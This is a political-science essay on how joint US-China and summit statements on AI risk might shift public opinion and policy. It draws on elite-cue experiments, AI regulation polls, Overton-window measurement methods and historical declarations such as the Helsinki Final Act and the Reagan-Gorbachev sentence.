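People often form a view of an unfamiliar subject by noticing which leaders and institutions support a position. Researchers call this following an elite cue. Two sets of experiments, neither about AI, suggest that who delivers a joint statement can matter a good deal.

In *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues (2011) tested whether support from an international institution makes Americans more willing to use military force. Their experiment described a hypothetical American intervention in East Timor. The institution's endorsement raised support among people who valued the institution and among people who lacked confidence in the president, for whom it served as an independent check.

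If this carries over to AI, a joint statement should help a leader most with people who didn't vote for him, because his own supporters already believe him. But the comparison is limited, because people have opinions about the United Nations, while hardly anyone has one about a series of AI summits that changes its host and name each time. It is also unclear how Americans would react to an endorsement from China. Some might conclude that the danger must be real if even Beijing accepts it, while others might suspect that China supports restraint because it wants the United States to slow down.

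*Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) examined the old saying that only Nixon could go to China. It defined a hawk as a leader with a reputation for favouring military solutions, and a dove as one with a reputation for favouring diplomacy. In one of its experiments, described in Mattes and Weeks (2018), a representative sample of 1,200 Americans were asked in April and May 2017 about an imaginary president in 2027, when relations with China over the Arctic were very tense. Half read that the president withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises, and the other half read that he left things as they were.

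Compared with doing nothing, conciliation raised disapproval of a dovish president by 35 percentage points and of a hawkish one by 12, a difference of 23 points. Mattes and Weeks then told respondents how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the gesture, both kinds of president lost support, but the dove lost more. If China responded in a friendly way, the hawk ended up more popular than if he had done nothing, while the dove was still less popular. Respondents were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk proposed it, and proposing it made him look more moderate.

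These numbers probably overstate the political danger of an AI statement. The imaginary president made a military concession on his own, whereas both sides endorse a joint statement and neither gives up anything as concrete as troops. The advantage for hawks should apply more generally, but it may not extend to every tough-talking leader. In 2018 Mattes and Weeks thought Trump might benefit from it in his talks with North Korea, but three other scholars doubted this in a separate piece in the same publication.

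For AI, a leader's reputation on technology may matter as much as his reputation on China. People might pay more attention to a warning of catastrophe from a president who has spent years opposing regulation than from one who has always worried about AI, because it would surprise them. No published experiment seems to have tested this.

American voters may be unusually open to such cues because they don't yet treat AI as a party issue. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 24% answered "about the same", the largest share for any issue in the survey. Among both Democrats and Republicans, 22% gave that answer, compared with 7% and 6% on immigration. But if one party's leader presents a statement as a personal triumph, the other party's voters may conclude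 that they should dislike it.

### Whether Americans would accept restraint if China joined

A joint statement with China should help most with voters who would support strict rules only if China restrains itself as well. Suppose 50% of Americans want strict rules whatever China does, 20% want them only if China does the same, and 30% oppose them anyway. A statement that convinces all of the second group raises support from 50% to 70%, and one that convinces half of them raises it to 60%.

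Researchers don't seem to have measured the size of the middle group. That would take an experiment in which some respondents read that China had joined an AI agreement and others read that it had refused. Existing polls give only indirect evidence, and much of it suggests that the first group is large. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports an April survey in which a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead in AI development. If the first group is large, a politician who says that Americans will never accept limits unless China goes first is wrong about many of them.

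But Americans also care about leading in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that public opinion broadly matches the White House's description of a race for dominance. People who were more familiar with AI applications considered American leadership more important. The two polls are compatible, because someone can think leadership is very important and still rank safety above it when forced to choose, but campaigners on either side could quote only the poll that supports their position.

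The wording of a question also changes the answer. In *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI policy, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight ways of asking. The lowest figure was for national-security testing of the most capable models, which is close to what governments discussed at Bletchley. Agreement was higher on human control, with 86% wanting a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. That question mentioned no drawbacks, and people could only agree or disagree, a format that tends to inflate agreement. The result still suggests that leaders like the phrase "human control" because very few voters will object to it.

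Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, avoided some of these problems by making people choose between whole policy packages. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States and 2,036 in China. Respondents saw pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals that varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they worked nationally or internationally. Across all seven countries, people chose a proposal about 12 percentage points more often if it put safety first. This preference was particularly strong in the United States.

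On the question closest to a joint statement, Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, while people in Britain, Germany, Brazil, India and South Africa preferred international ones. So an American president can't count on gaining support for an AI policy by making it international, but doesn't risk losing much either. However, "international" in this study could mean an agreement with allies, and some respondents might have answered differently if the proposal had named China.

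Americans' attitudes to China are mixed. Montanaro (2026), in *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs, Iran and world standing?*, reported a May poll in which Americans largely saw China as an economic rival seeking global dominance but also wanted to keep a strong trading relationship with it. They don't necessarily share Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead in AI. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 31% of men and 41% of women said China was more advanced, while 18% of men and 7% of women said the United States was. A voter who thinks China is ahead might welcome a deal that restrains China, or might want no restraint until the United States catches up. Either way, arguing for a joint statement on the premise that the United States is ahead means relying on a claim that many voters don't believe.

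### Chinese audiences

Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of AI regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, along with the British and the Americans. The Chinese respondents preferred government control to company control and national rules to international ones, and they showed less interest in foreign involvement than people in most of the other countries. They leaned towards safety over innovation, but by so little that it could easily be due to chance, so they may also be less willing than people in most of the other countries to give up growth for safety.

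Surveys in China should be read with some caution. People may give answers that match official positions because they think it's safer, or because they learned about the subject from state media. In the second case the answers could still be sincere, but Chinese opinion would partly follow the government's line and couldn't be treated as independent pressure on it.

Xi's preferred wording fits these attitudes well. At the White House on 24 September 2026, he said that the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to develop and manage AI for good and keep it "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). He used the same phrase in Shenzhen eight weeks later. It lets him acknowledge a danger without accepting any foreign authority or asking Chinese companies to slow down. By saying that both countries have this capability and responsibility,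 he also puts China on a level with the United States, which may please Chinese readers more than the part about AI.

The repetition also has a purpose. Chinese officials and state media tend to copy a leader's set phrases closely, so an official who wants stricter testing of models can quote "human control" in support, but an official who thinks existing controls are enough can quote it too.

Such a phrase probably does not bind Xi. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs require a free press, because people can't punish a foreign policy failure they haven't reliably heard about. After the Geneva talks of 2024, each government left the other's complaint out of its account, but American journalists were free to report both. If China failed to use the incident channel, Chinese readers might learn of it only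 from a government denial.

But Chinese leaders aren't free of public opinion. In survey experiments on territorial disputes, published in 2019, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe found that Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction if their government had explicitly threatened force. But they approved of tough, vague threats even when nothing followed. These results support the same conclusion about vague wording, and they suggest that a leader may gain support from words he never has to act on. Other senior officials may also be able to punish a leader for a bad bargain, even one the public doesn't know about, but outsiders rarely see them do so.

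### Presentations that misfire

The most common failure is overselling. One example is the British press release after Seoul, which used the word "commit" to describe what 27 nations had done. Gill's commentary suggests that even well-informed readers can pick up an inflated version. Gill listed, among Sunak's concrete achievements at Bletchley, a multilateral agreement for governments to test AI models and for developers to submit to testing. The document was only a chair's statement, and the companies' promise was voluntary. A reader who believed there was a firm agreement would see less need for a law on testing, and might feel misled after learning the details.

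A statement can also look like weakness, especially when it involves a rival. Before Bletchley, Sunak's predecessor Liz Truss urged him to withdraw China's invitation. Sunak answered in a speech on 26 October 2023 that no AI strategy was serious unless it at least tried to engage all the leading AI powers. He admitted that inviting China might not have been easy, but said it was right. This was a good defence because it presented the invitation as the harder choice and would have held up even if China had stayed away, since he promised no particular result. Keeping China out of the session on model testing also gave critics less to attack.

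Sunak then sought approval from Elon Musk, who told him in a public interview after the summit that China's involvement was "essential". Gill thought Sunak appeared to have survived the controversy, but that the interview might strike an ordinary viewer as devaluing the office of prime minister. Musk's support may have reassured people who admire technology entrepreneurs, but it did less to reassure anyone who already worried that these entrepreneurs have too much influence over governments.

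Treasury Secretary Bessent tried to answer the charge of weakness in advance. On 10 November 2026, nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, he told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that "we should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, The Straits Times reported. He added that the AI dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He presented co-operation as something tough-minded people do because they distrust the other side. Mattes and Weeks's results suggest that this is a sensible way to win support for it. The restrictions on Chinese access to chips that followed six days later fit the same image, though nobody has shown that officials timed them for that reason.

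Bessent's approach has its own weakness, because Americans who hear mainly that China can't be trusted may doubt that it will restrain itself. His speech is a better argument for a channel to report incidents, which is useful even between enemies, than for a promise to hold back dangerous models, which requires some trust or inspections.

Trump gave the clearest example of using a supposed agreement to justify inaction. Before his September meeting with Xi, he wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also", according to Mint. Weeks earlier he had asked American AI companies not to slow down. He was telling Americans that their rival wanted no new limits either, so there was no point in asking for any. In the invented figures above, that message would give the middle 20% of voters, who want rules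 only if China accepts them, a reason to stop wanting rules.

Schmidt had used foreign demands at Bonn to overcome opposition to a policy he wanted, whereas Trump used China's alleged agreement as a reason to leave policy alone. Voters couldn't check Trump's claim. It was partly plausible, since neither government had publicly proposed that the two countries limit their most advanced models, but it doesn't fit well with what China said. Xi called for human control on the same day, and China has long objected to American restrictions on chip exports, which are part of AI policy "exactly where it is".

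Trump was a little more cautious in Shenzhen. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian report, he told the APEC meeting that AI was almost entirely positive but had some negative aspects that required great care. He then said that the United States would not allow "globalist" regulation. Americans could therefore quote the speech to argue either for or against new safety rules.

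A drafter can make this kind of presentation harder by including a shared sentence saying that current safeguards are not enough. A leader who endorsed it could still do nothing, but he couldn't easily tell voters that the other side was content with things as they are. The AI passages the two governments published after the September summit contain no such sentence.

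## How to test whether the range of acceptable positions has moved

The range of acceptable positions, usually called the Overton window, is the set of policies that a politician can publicly support without serious political damage. Anyone can claim that a joint statement has shifted it, because a shift can mean anything from a change in voters' private opinions to a new bill. To test the claim, a researcher has to choose which of these to measure, preferably before the statement comes out.

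### Where the idea comes from

Joseph Overton developed the idea in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. According to the Mackinac Center (2025), he wanted to explain to potential donors how an organisation that doesn't contest elections or vote on laws could still influence policy. He arranged the options on any issue along a line from least to most government interference, and argued that politicians could feasibly enact only some of them. Overton died in 2003. Lehman (2009), a colleague who later became the centre's president, recalls building a presentation around the idea, which he and others named after Overton.

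In the original version of the Overton window, the Mackinac Center holds that the window can shift, expand or shrink, but that politicians rarely move it themselves. Usually, it says, society's values change slowly and politicians follow. This gives little encouragement to people who draft joint statements. The Center is a think tank that raises money to persuade the public, so it has an obvious reason to hold this view, though it may still be right.

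The centre has also written that the window depends on what politicians "believe they can support and still win re-election", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window*. Politicians can misjudge voters, and when they do, a credible signal could change what they are willing to propose without changing any voter's mind. This is the most plausible way for a joint statement to work.

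*Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026) comes closer to a measurable definition. In its simulation of online debate, people are penalized for voicing an attitude outside the window. The "hard" window has a fixed width, while the "soft" one runs between the most extreme views that a person remembers hearing on each side. A joint statement could widen a soft window only by going further than anything people had already heard, and a text that dozens of governments accept rarely does that. A more moderate statement would have to work by making people more willing to say what they already think.

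### Four things that can move separately

| What might move | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Private attitudes | Ask people anonymously whether they want, for example, compulsory testing of frontier models |
| Perceived norms | Ask them what share of other voters, or of their colleagues, want it |
| Willingness to speak publicly | Compare what people say or do anonymously with what they say or do when others can see |
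| Proposals by politicians | Count the bills, amendments and speeches that call for it |

A perceived norm is what a person believes others think or approve of, and it can be badly wrong. In 1968, most White Americans greatly overestimated how many other White Americans supported racial segregation. People who make this mistake may keep quiet about a view that most of their neighbours share.

The distinction matters for AI because the polls described earlier suggest that many American voters already favour strict rules. A statement can't do much to persuade those voters, but it might show legislators that the position is more common than they thought, or make it politically safer for them to express it publicly. A researcher who polled only private attitudes would miss both effects.

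Willingness to speak is the hardest of the four to measure, but political scientists have found ways to do it. In *Parliamentary Representation and the Normalization of Radical Right Support*, Valentim (2021) used the fact that voting is secret and answering a survey is less so. If a party wins 8% of the vote but only 5% of people tell interviewers they voted for it, some of its voters are probably hiding their choice. Valentim compared this under-reporting for radical right parties just above and just below the vote share needed to enter parliament, and argues that winning seats makes their voters more willing to show preferences they already held.

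In *What Would You Say?*, Schulz (2024) asked people which political catchphrases they would use in an imaginary social setting, and varied the setting at random. A researcher could adapt this for AI by asking legislative staff what they would say about pausing AI training if it came up at a party meeting, in scenarios with and without a joint statement. The answers would still be self-reports, and people may overestimate how brave they would be.

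### How one voice could start others

Legislators who agree in private may all stay silent because each is waiting for someone else. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models such situations by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

Suppose ten legislators would support mandatory testing of AI models, but each will say so only after a certain number of others have. Their thresholds are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Because no one has a threshold of 0, all ten stay silent.

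Now suppose the government endorses a joint statement calling for such testing, and the legislators count it as one voice. The two with thresholds of 1 speak, which makes three voices. That is enough for the legislators with thresholds of 2 and 3, whose speeches bring the total to five, and so on. After five rounds all ten have spoken, although none has changed their mind about AI.

If the thresholds are 1, 1, 4, 4 and higher, the same statement prompts only the first two legislators to speak. That brings the total to three voices, and everyone else is still waiting for a fourth. This would happen even if the other eight all had thresholds of exactly 4. The average threshold would then be 3.4, compared with 4.6 in the first group, so the group that stayed mostly silent would on average have been readier to speak than the group in which everyone spoke. For this reason, Granovetter warned against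 inferring what individuals want from what a group does.

A similar process may explain some political surprises. Kuran argued in *Now out of Never* (1991) that East Europeans hid their dislike of communist rule so well that they misled everyone, including themselves, about the chance of a successful uprising. Open opposition could then grow very quickly in 1989 once enough people lost their fear.

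The model is only a possible explanation, because Granovetter did not test it on real events, as Macy and Evtushenko (2020) point out in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. They also found in simulations that a group with nobody willing to start can start anyway if its members occasionally act out of turn. One legislator acting more boldly than usual could therefore set off the cascade without any joint statement, and a researcher might wrongly credit a statement published that week.

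Legislators also may not count a statement as a voice. They may listen only to colleagues in their own party, or treat an endorsement by a president they oppose as a reason to stay quiet. The process can also reverse. If a new government disowns the statement, the legislators who relied on it may fall silent, and then those who relied on them may do the same.

A researcher could check some of the model's predictions. If the model is right, legislators will speak in sequence, starting with the privately sympathetic ones, and later speakers will mention earlier ones. If all ten speak on the same day, a party leader probably asked them to.

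### A court ruling on same-sex marriage

No published experiment seems to follow an AI statement through all of these steps. The two closest studies are on other topics, and both find that norms can change without private attitudes changing.

*The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (Tankard and Paluck, 2017) examines the June 2015 ruling that gave same-sex couples throughout the United States the right to marry. Before the ruling, Tankard and Paluck ran an experiment with 1,673 people, described in Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017). Half read that experts expected the Court to rule in favour of same-sex marriage, and half read that experts expected it to rule against. Those who read that a favourable ruling was likely gave higher estimates of public support, and their own attitudes also became more favourable.

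Tankard and Paluck then surveyed 1,063 people five times in the months around the real decision. Just after it, participants became more likely to believe that Americans supported same-sex marriage and that support would keep growing. The change was still there weeks later among both liberals and conservatives. This time, participants' own attitudes did not change.

A prediction in a short article changed private attitudes in the experiment, but the actual ruling, which got far more publicity, did not change them among the people surveyed. So researchers who test a joint statement only by showing it to people online may well find effects on attitudes that never appear outside the test.

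It is also unclear how much the Court did by itself, because participants could have been learning from the reaction to the ruling. People celebrated in the streets, and the White House was lit up in rainbow colours. Clark, Paluck and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, had a chance to separate the effect of a ruling from that of the reaction in 2022, when the Court removed the constitutional right to abortion against prevailing public opinion. They conducted 5,489 interviews with a panel before the draft decision leaked, after the leak and after the official release. Personal opinions about abortion again did not respond directly to the ruling. But people came to believe that more Americans supported abortion rights, even though the Court had ruled against those rights. Clark and colleagues attribute this to the extensive coverage of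 opposition to the ruling.

Members of the same research group report in Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* that this shift was about half as large after the leak as in 2015. If they are right that people learn mainly from the visible reaction, a joint statement that draws no reaction should have almost no effect on perceived norms, whatever its wording. A statement that provoked loud opposition could even convince people that fewer of their fellow citizens worry about AI.

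Other differences also give reason to doubt that the 2015 result carries over to diplomacy. The Court changed the law for the whole country on a question that nearly everyone understood, and Americans could regard it as their own institution. A joint statement changes no law, comes partly from foreign governments, and concerns a risk on which many people don't know what their neighbours think. This uncertainty could make a statement more effective, since vague beliefs may be easier to change, but people have to hear about the statement first.

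### An election result and xenophobia

Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, measured behaviour as well as beliefs. In 2018 they recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. They told some participants that Hillary Clinton had won the central county in the 2016 election, and others that Donald Trump had won the wider metropolitan area. Both statements were true, but they gave different impressions of local politics.

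The researchers then offered every participant extra money for authorising a donation to a strongly anti-immigration organisation. They assured half of them that their decision would stay anonymous. The others read that the researchers would post individual decisions on a website for participants from the area, with hints that their names might appear.

| What participants learned | Donated when anonymous | Donated when others might see |
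|---|---|---|
| Clinton won | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won | 31% | 33% |

Among people who had read about Clinton's win, donations were 10 points lower when they expected others to find out about their decision. Among those who had read about Trump's win, that gap disappeared. Private donations were almost identical in the two groups, so the news seems to have made people who already held xenophobic views more willing to act on them in public, rather than making anyone more xenophobic. Participants told about Trump's win also thought that more local voters shared an anti-immigrant view (50.1% on average, compared with 42.6%), but they answered this after the donation decision, which could have influenced their answers.

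The main experiment can't show whether Trump's win removed a stigma or Clinton's win created one, because every participant heard about one win or the other. An earlier experiment around the 2016 election suggests Trump's popularity removed the stigma.

Bursztyn and colleagues also asked 1,830 Democrats to divide $2 between themselves and someone who had made the donation. The Democrats gave more to a donor who had acted publicly in an area Trump won, presumably because such a donor might have been going along with the neighbours. Similarly, after a joint statement, opponents might punish a legislator less for echoing it, but they would also learn less about what the legislator believes.

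Election results are direct evidence of what millions of people want, while a joint statement shows what governments were willing to endorse, so a voter could reasonably learn nothing from it about public opinion. Xenophobia was also a stigmatised view that some people were hiding, but few people have a similar reason to hide support for testing AI models. The finding might apply better to positions that sound extreme, such as halting the training of the most capable models, or to legislators who fear looking hostile to business.

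### Research designs and how they mislead

A survey experiment is the best way to find out whether particular words or signatories have an effect, but it makes people read something they would otherwise have ignored. If reading a statement raises support for testing by 8 percentage points, but only 5% of the public hears of it, national support rises by only 0.4 points.

Surveying people before and after a statement measures its effect on its real audience, but also the effects of everything else that happened between the surveys. President Biden signed his executive order on AI two days before the Bletchley summit, so comparing polls from early October and late November 2023 would measure the combined effect of both events and the publicity around them. A shorter gap reduces this problem but picks up only immediate reactions. Tankard and Paluck's five surveys were better than two would have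 been because they made it possible to check whether the jump departed from an existing trend.

Comparing countries that signed with countries that didn't removes changes common to both groups. If support for testing rises by 6 points among signers and 4 among non-signers, the statement's estimated effect is 2 points. But governments choose whether to sign, and the two groups may already be moving in different directions when they make that choice. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration for political reasons that would have influenced their AI policy anyway. Valentim could compare parties that barely entered parliament with parties that barely missed it, but joint statements have no similar cutoff between countries that sign and countries that don't.

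People in non-signatory countries can also learn about a joint statement from the news. Bursztyn and colleagues cite work by Giani and Méon that found Trump's election affected racial bias outside the United States. If a joint statement similarly affects attitudes in non-signatory countries, subtracting the change in those countries will understate its effect.

Researchers could make a better comparison using American states, because 35 of them had legalised same-sex marriage at different times before the Supreme Court ruled on it. Inverse reported that anti-gay bias fell about twice as fast after a state legalised same-sex marriage as it had before, but rose after the federal ruling in the 15 states that had not legalised it themselves. The study followed attitudes for more than a decade, which may be why it found changes that Tankard and Paluck's five months of surveys did not. A national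 average would also have partly hidden these changes, because bias fell in some states and rose in others.

Counts of parliamentary speech directly measure what politicians say, and the records are free and go back decades. There is some evidence that speeches also reflect how politicians act. *Database of Parliamentary Speeches in Ireland, 1919-2013* (2017) reports that ministers' positions on spending, estimated from their speeches, matched their departments' spending almost perfectly. The relationship was looser in the US Congress, where *Revisiting Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.77 over time between the party gap estimated from speeches and a standard measure based on votes.

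Raw counts can still mislead. *Look Who's Talking* (2017) found that opposition parties in New Zealand spoke more words in total than the governing party despite having fewer members. A party that worries about AI may therefore talk about it more after losing an election, even if nobody has changed position. The share of each party's speeches that mention AI is a safer measure. The researcher should also record whether the speaker supports the policy, since a member who calls AI catastrophe a fantasy uses the same keywords as one who fears it. Finally, the researcher should leave out debates about the statement itself. Otherwise, the hearing at which members of parliament questioned Clifford a week after Bletchley would look like a surge of interest caused by the summit.

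### How many people a poll needs

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people before a statement, and a different 1,000 after it, whether they support compulsory testing, and about half say yes each time. The margin of error on the difference between the two polls is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 4.4 percentage points, so a rise from 50% to 53% could easily be chance.

Detecting a small change takes much larger polls. For an 80% chance of detecting a true change of size *d*, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each poll needs about (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / *d*² people.

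| True change | People needed in each poll |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 0.4 points | 245,000 |

Bursztyn and colleagues had roughly 400 people in each of their four groups, which was enough to detect the 10-point gap they found. But no ordinary poll could detect the 0.4-point effect in the example above, even if the statement strongly influenced everyone who heard of it.

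With only 1,000 people in each poll, a true change of 2 points would be statistically significant about one time in seven. In almost all of those cases, the estimated change would be at least 4.4 points, more than twice the real one. If people publicise only the polls with significant results, statements will look much more effective than they are.

Interviewing the same people before and after a statement removes chance differences between the two samples. If their answers before and after have a correlation of 0.8, about 2,000 people are enough to detect a 2-point change. However, some will drop out, and being asked about AI may make the rest pay more attention to it. Comparing the change in signatory countries with the change in non-signatory countries requires four polls, each with about 19,600 people, to detect a 2-point difference between the changes.

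A survey that finds no significant change may have been too small to detect one. In *Differential Effects of the US Supreme Court's Same-Sex Marriage Decision*, Perrin, Smith and colleagues (2017) surveyed separate samples before the 2015 ruling, after it and a year later, and found no overall change in support for gay rights. The three samples totalled 407 people. If they were equal in size, the margin of error for a change between any two would be about 12 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, so the study could have missed a fairly large change.

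### Deciding in advance what counts

A researcher who tests many measures after a statement comes out is likely to find an apparent shift by chance. Applying four measures to five policies gives 20 possible tests. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is about 64%. A result is much more convincing if the researcher chooses and publishes one main measure, a date and a minimum change before the statement comes out.

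For AI, the researcher could start by listing five policies from least to most strict: no new rules (1), voluntary testing (2), compulsory testing (3), licences for training frontier models (4) and a halt to training them (5). A policy might count as acceptable if at least three legislators from each of the two largest parties have argued for it in the past year and their leaders haven't disowned them. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement and would differ between parliaments. Suppose policies 1 to 3 meet this test before the statement.

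| Acceptable policies a year later | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | No change |
| 1 to 4 | Widening |
| 2 to 4 | Shift towards stricter rules |
| 2 to 3 | Narrowing, because having no rules is no longer acceptable |
| 1 to 2 | Narrowing, because compulsory testing is no longer acceptable |

Supporters of a statement will probably check whether licensing has become an acceptable position but forget to check whether compulsory testing is still one. Compulsory testing could become unacceptable if the statement praises voluntary co-operation and ministers begin to treat anything stronger as a break with an international consensus.

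Legislators may stop calling for a policy because it has become law, or because a war or a recession takes up their time, so their silence alone doesn't show that the range of acceptable positions has narrowed. The researcher should look for signs that supporting the policy hurts a politician, such as a party leader rebuking a member for proposing compulsory testing, or a survey experiment in which voters turn against an imaginary candidate who supports it. The researcher should also record how ministers reply to calls for compulsory testing. If they used to argue about its merits and now say that the international statement has already dealt with the matter, the statement may have made the policy harder to propose.

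## What declarations in other fields have changed

The oldest joint statement on catastrophic AI risk dates from 2023, so people who expect such statements to change policy usually argue from declarations on other subjects. Four of these have enough evidence to examine: the Helsinki Final Act, a sentence about nuclear war that Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on in 1985, the Paris climate agreement and the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The last two are treaties, but their supporters rely on persuasion much as they would with a joint statement, because a country that misses its emissions target under the Paris agreement faces no legal penalty and no nuclear-armed state has joined the ban.

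### The Helsinki Final Act

In *The Helsinki Effect*, the political scientist Daniel Thomas (2001) argues that the human rights norms in the Helsinki Final Act contributed directly to the end of communist rule in eastern Europe, which is the most ambitious claim made for a non-binding text. Thirty-five governments signed the Final Act in August 1975, including the United States, the Soviet Union and nearly every country in Europe. Soviet leaders wanted the West to accept Europe's postwar borders, and they agreed to clauses on human rights as part of the deal.

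Those clauses probably looked harmless. In a review of *The Helsinki Effect*, LeBlanc (2002) notes that the governments also affirmed the principle of non-intervention in one another's internal affairs, which appears to contradict the clauses. According to LeBlanc, people widely assumed at the time that non-intervention would prevail if the two principles conflicted.

But the governments had also confirmed that individuals have a right to know and act on their rights, and they had promised to publish the text, which Soviet newspapers printed in full. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten other people founded the Moscow Helsinki Group, which collected reports of abuses and sent them to the governments that had signed. In January 1977 Czechoslovak dissidents issued Charter 77, which listed their government's promises and described how it was breaking them. Later that year, Western delegations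 raised such complaints in Belgrade, at a review meeting scheduled in the Final Act.

Thomas interviewed dozens of officials and activists to trace this history. In his account, the Final Act changed the agenda of East–West relations and gave opposition groups a common platform. Few people dispute that dissidents used the text, but there is disagreement about how much this contributed to the events of 1989.

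Sceptics argue more simply that communist rule ended because the Soviet economy was failing and Gorbachev would not send troops to save his allies. The Soviet authorities had crushed the Moscow group years earlier. Orlov went to a labour camp, and the few members still free disbanded the group in 1982. Poland's Solidarity, the largest opposition movement in the region, grew out of strikes over food prices and the sacking of a shipyard worker.

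Comparing countries gives the sceptics some support. Romania signed the Final Act, as Poland did, but its government faced very little organised opposition until 1989. Albania was the only communist country in Europe that didn't sign, and its communist rulers also lost power, a little later than the others. So signing was not enough to produce a movement, and communist governments could fall without having signed. The comparison is still consistent with a weaker version of Thomas's argument, in which the Final Act helped people attract foreign support where they were already willing to organise.

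Dissidents could also quote the United Nations covenant on civil and political rights, which contains many of the same rights, is legally binding and took effect in March 1976. Charter 77 cites both documents, so it is hard to tell which one prompted it. But activists in Moscow, Ukraine and Lithuania named their groups after Helsinki, probably because the Final Act gave them a list of Western governments to write to and a date when those governments would meet. Their choice is the best evidence in any of the four cases that a non-binding text can be more useful than a binding one.

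### The Reagan–Gorbachev sentence

At their Geneva summit in November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in a joint statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and that neither side would seek military superiority (Reagan Library, 1985).

The American and Soviet delegations came to the 1985 Geneva summit without an agreed draft, and officials finished the joint statement in the early hours of the last day. American officials had no difficulty with the sentence "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" because Reagan had used it in speeches since 1982. The Russian version says "unleashed" instead of "fought". A country that retaliates against a nuclear attack is fighting a nuclear war, but it could deny that it had unleashed one.

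The two leaders presented the result very differently. Gorbachev repeatedly stressed the anti-war sentence at home and played down his sharp disagreement with Reagan over space weapons, according to the National Security Archive, an American research institute that publishes declassified documents. Reagan claimed victory, saying he had protected his missile defence programme and pressed Gorbachev on human rights.

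Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987, which abolished a class of missiles. They repeated the sentence from their 1985 statement in Moscow in 1988, as an abridged text from Alpha History shows. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) followed in 1991. In the European Leadership Network's *What is the Reagan-Gorbachev Formula?*, a group of former ministers, officers and diplomats claims that the 1985 statement "paved the way" for both treaties.

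The order of events fits this claim, but no study seems to have isolated the effect of the sentence. In the same statement, the two leaders promised to speed up nuclear talks that their governments had agreed on in January 1985, two months before Gorbachev came to power. He also had strong economic reasons to cut military spending. Leaders who have decided to negotiate will probably endorse a sentence like this one willingly, so it could be a sign of the change that led to the treaties and not a cause. The National Security Archive considers the summit important mainly because the two sides learned about each other.

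In June 2021 Biden and Putin reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". China had already endorsed the sentence, which left Britain and France as the only holdouts among the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, according to the European Leadership Network. The network called the sentence "trivial" if taken literally and criticised the two governments for resisting it. Britain and France then accepted it, and all five powers published it in a joint statement on 3 January 2022.

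Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and three days later Putin put his nuclear forces on a higher state of alert. The invasion did not strictly break the January statement, because the sentence covers only nuclear war. But Russia already had about 100,000 troops near the Ukrainian border when it endorsed the text. A government can evidently agree that a catastrophe must never happen while preparing to do something that makes it more likely.

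Critics of nuclear threats could now quote the statement, as Biden did at the United Nations in September 2022 when he condemned Russia's. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the months that followed, but deterrence and private warnings could explain that just as well. The effect on British policy is easier to check. Britain had raised the limit on its warhead stockpile in March 2021, and it kept the higher limit after endorsing the statement.

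### The Paris climate agreement

Under the Paris agreement of December 2015, each country sets its own target for cutting emissions. That makes comparisons between countries unreliable, so *International commitments and domestic opinion* (Tingley and Tomz, 2019) used survey experiments instead.

In late 2018 they asked 2,230 Americans to imagine the near future. Some read that the United States had joined the agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25% within ten years, and others that it had refused to join. Everyone then compared a 25% cut costing the average household $32 a month, a 10% cut costing $10 a month, and no action. A further experiment changed the pledge to 10% or 30%. The table shows what percentage preferred the stricter policy in each pair.

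| Choice | No pledge | 10% pledge | 25% pledge | 30% pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% cut or no action | 64 | 76 | 78 | 69 |
| 25% cut or 10% cut | 36 | 28 | 65 | 57 |
| 10% cut or no action | 74 | 84 | 75 | 71 |

The largest effect is in the middle row, where a matching pledge raised support for the more expensive cut from about a third to nearly two-thirds, and from 24% to 50% among Republicans. Telling people that the agreement had no penalties did not change their answers.

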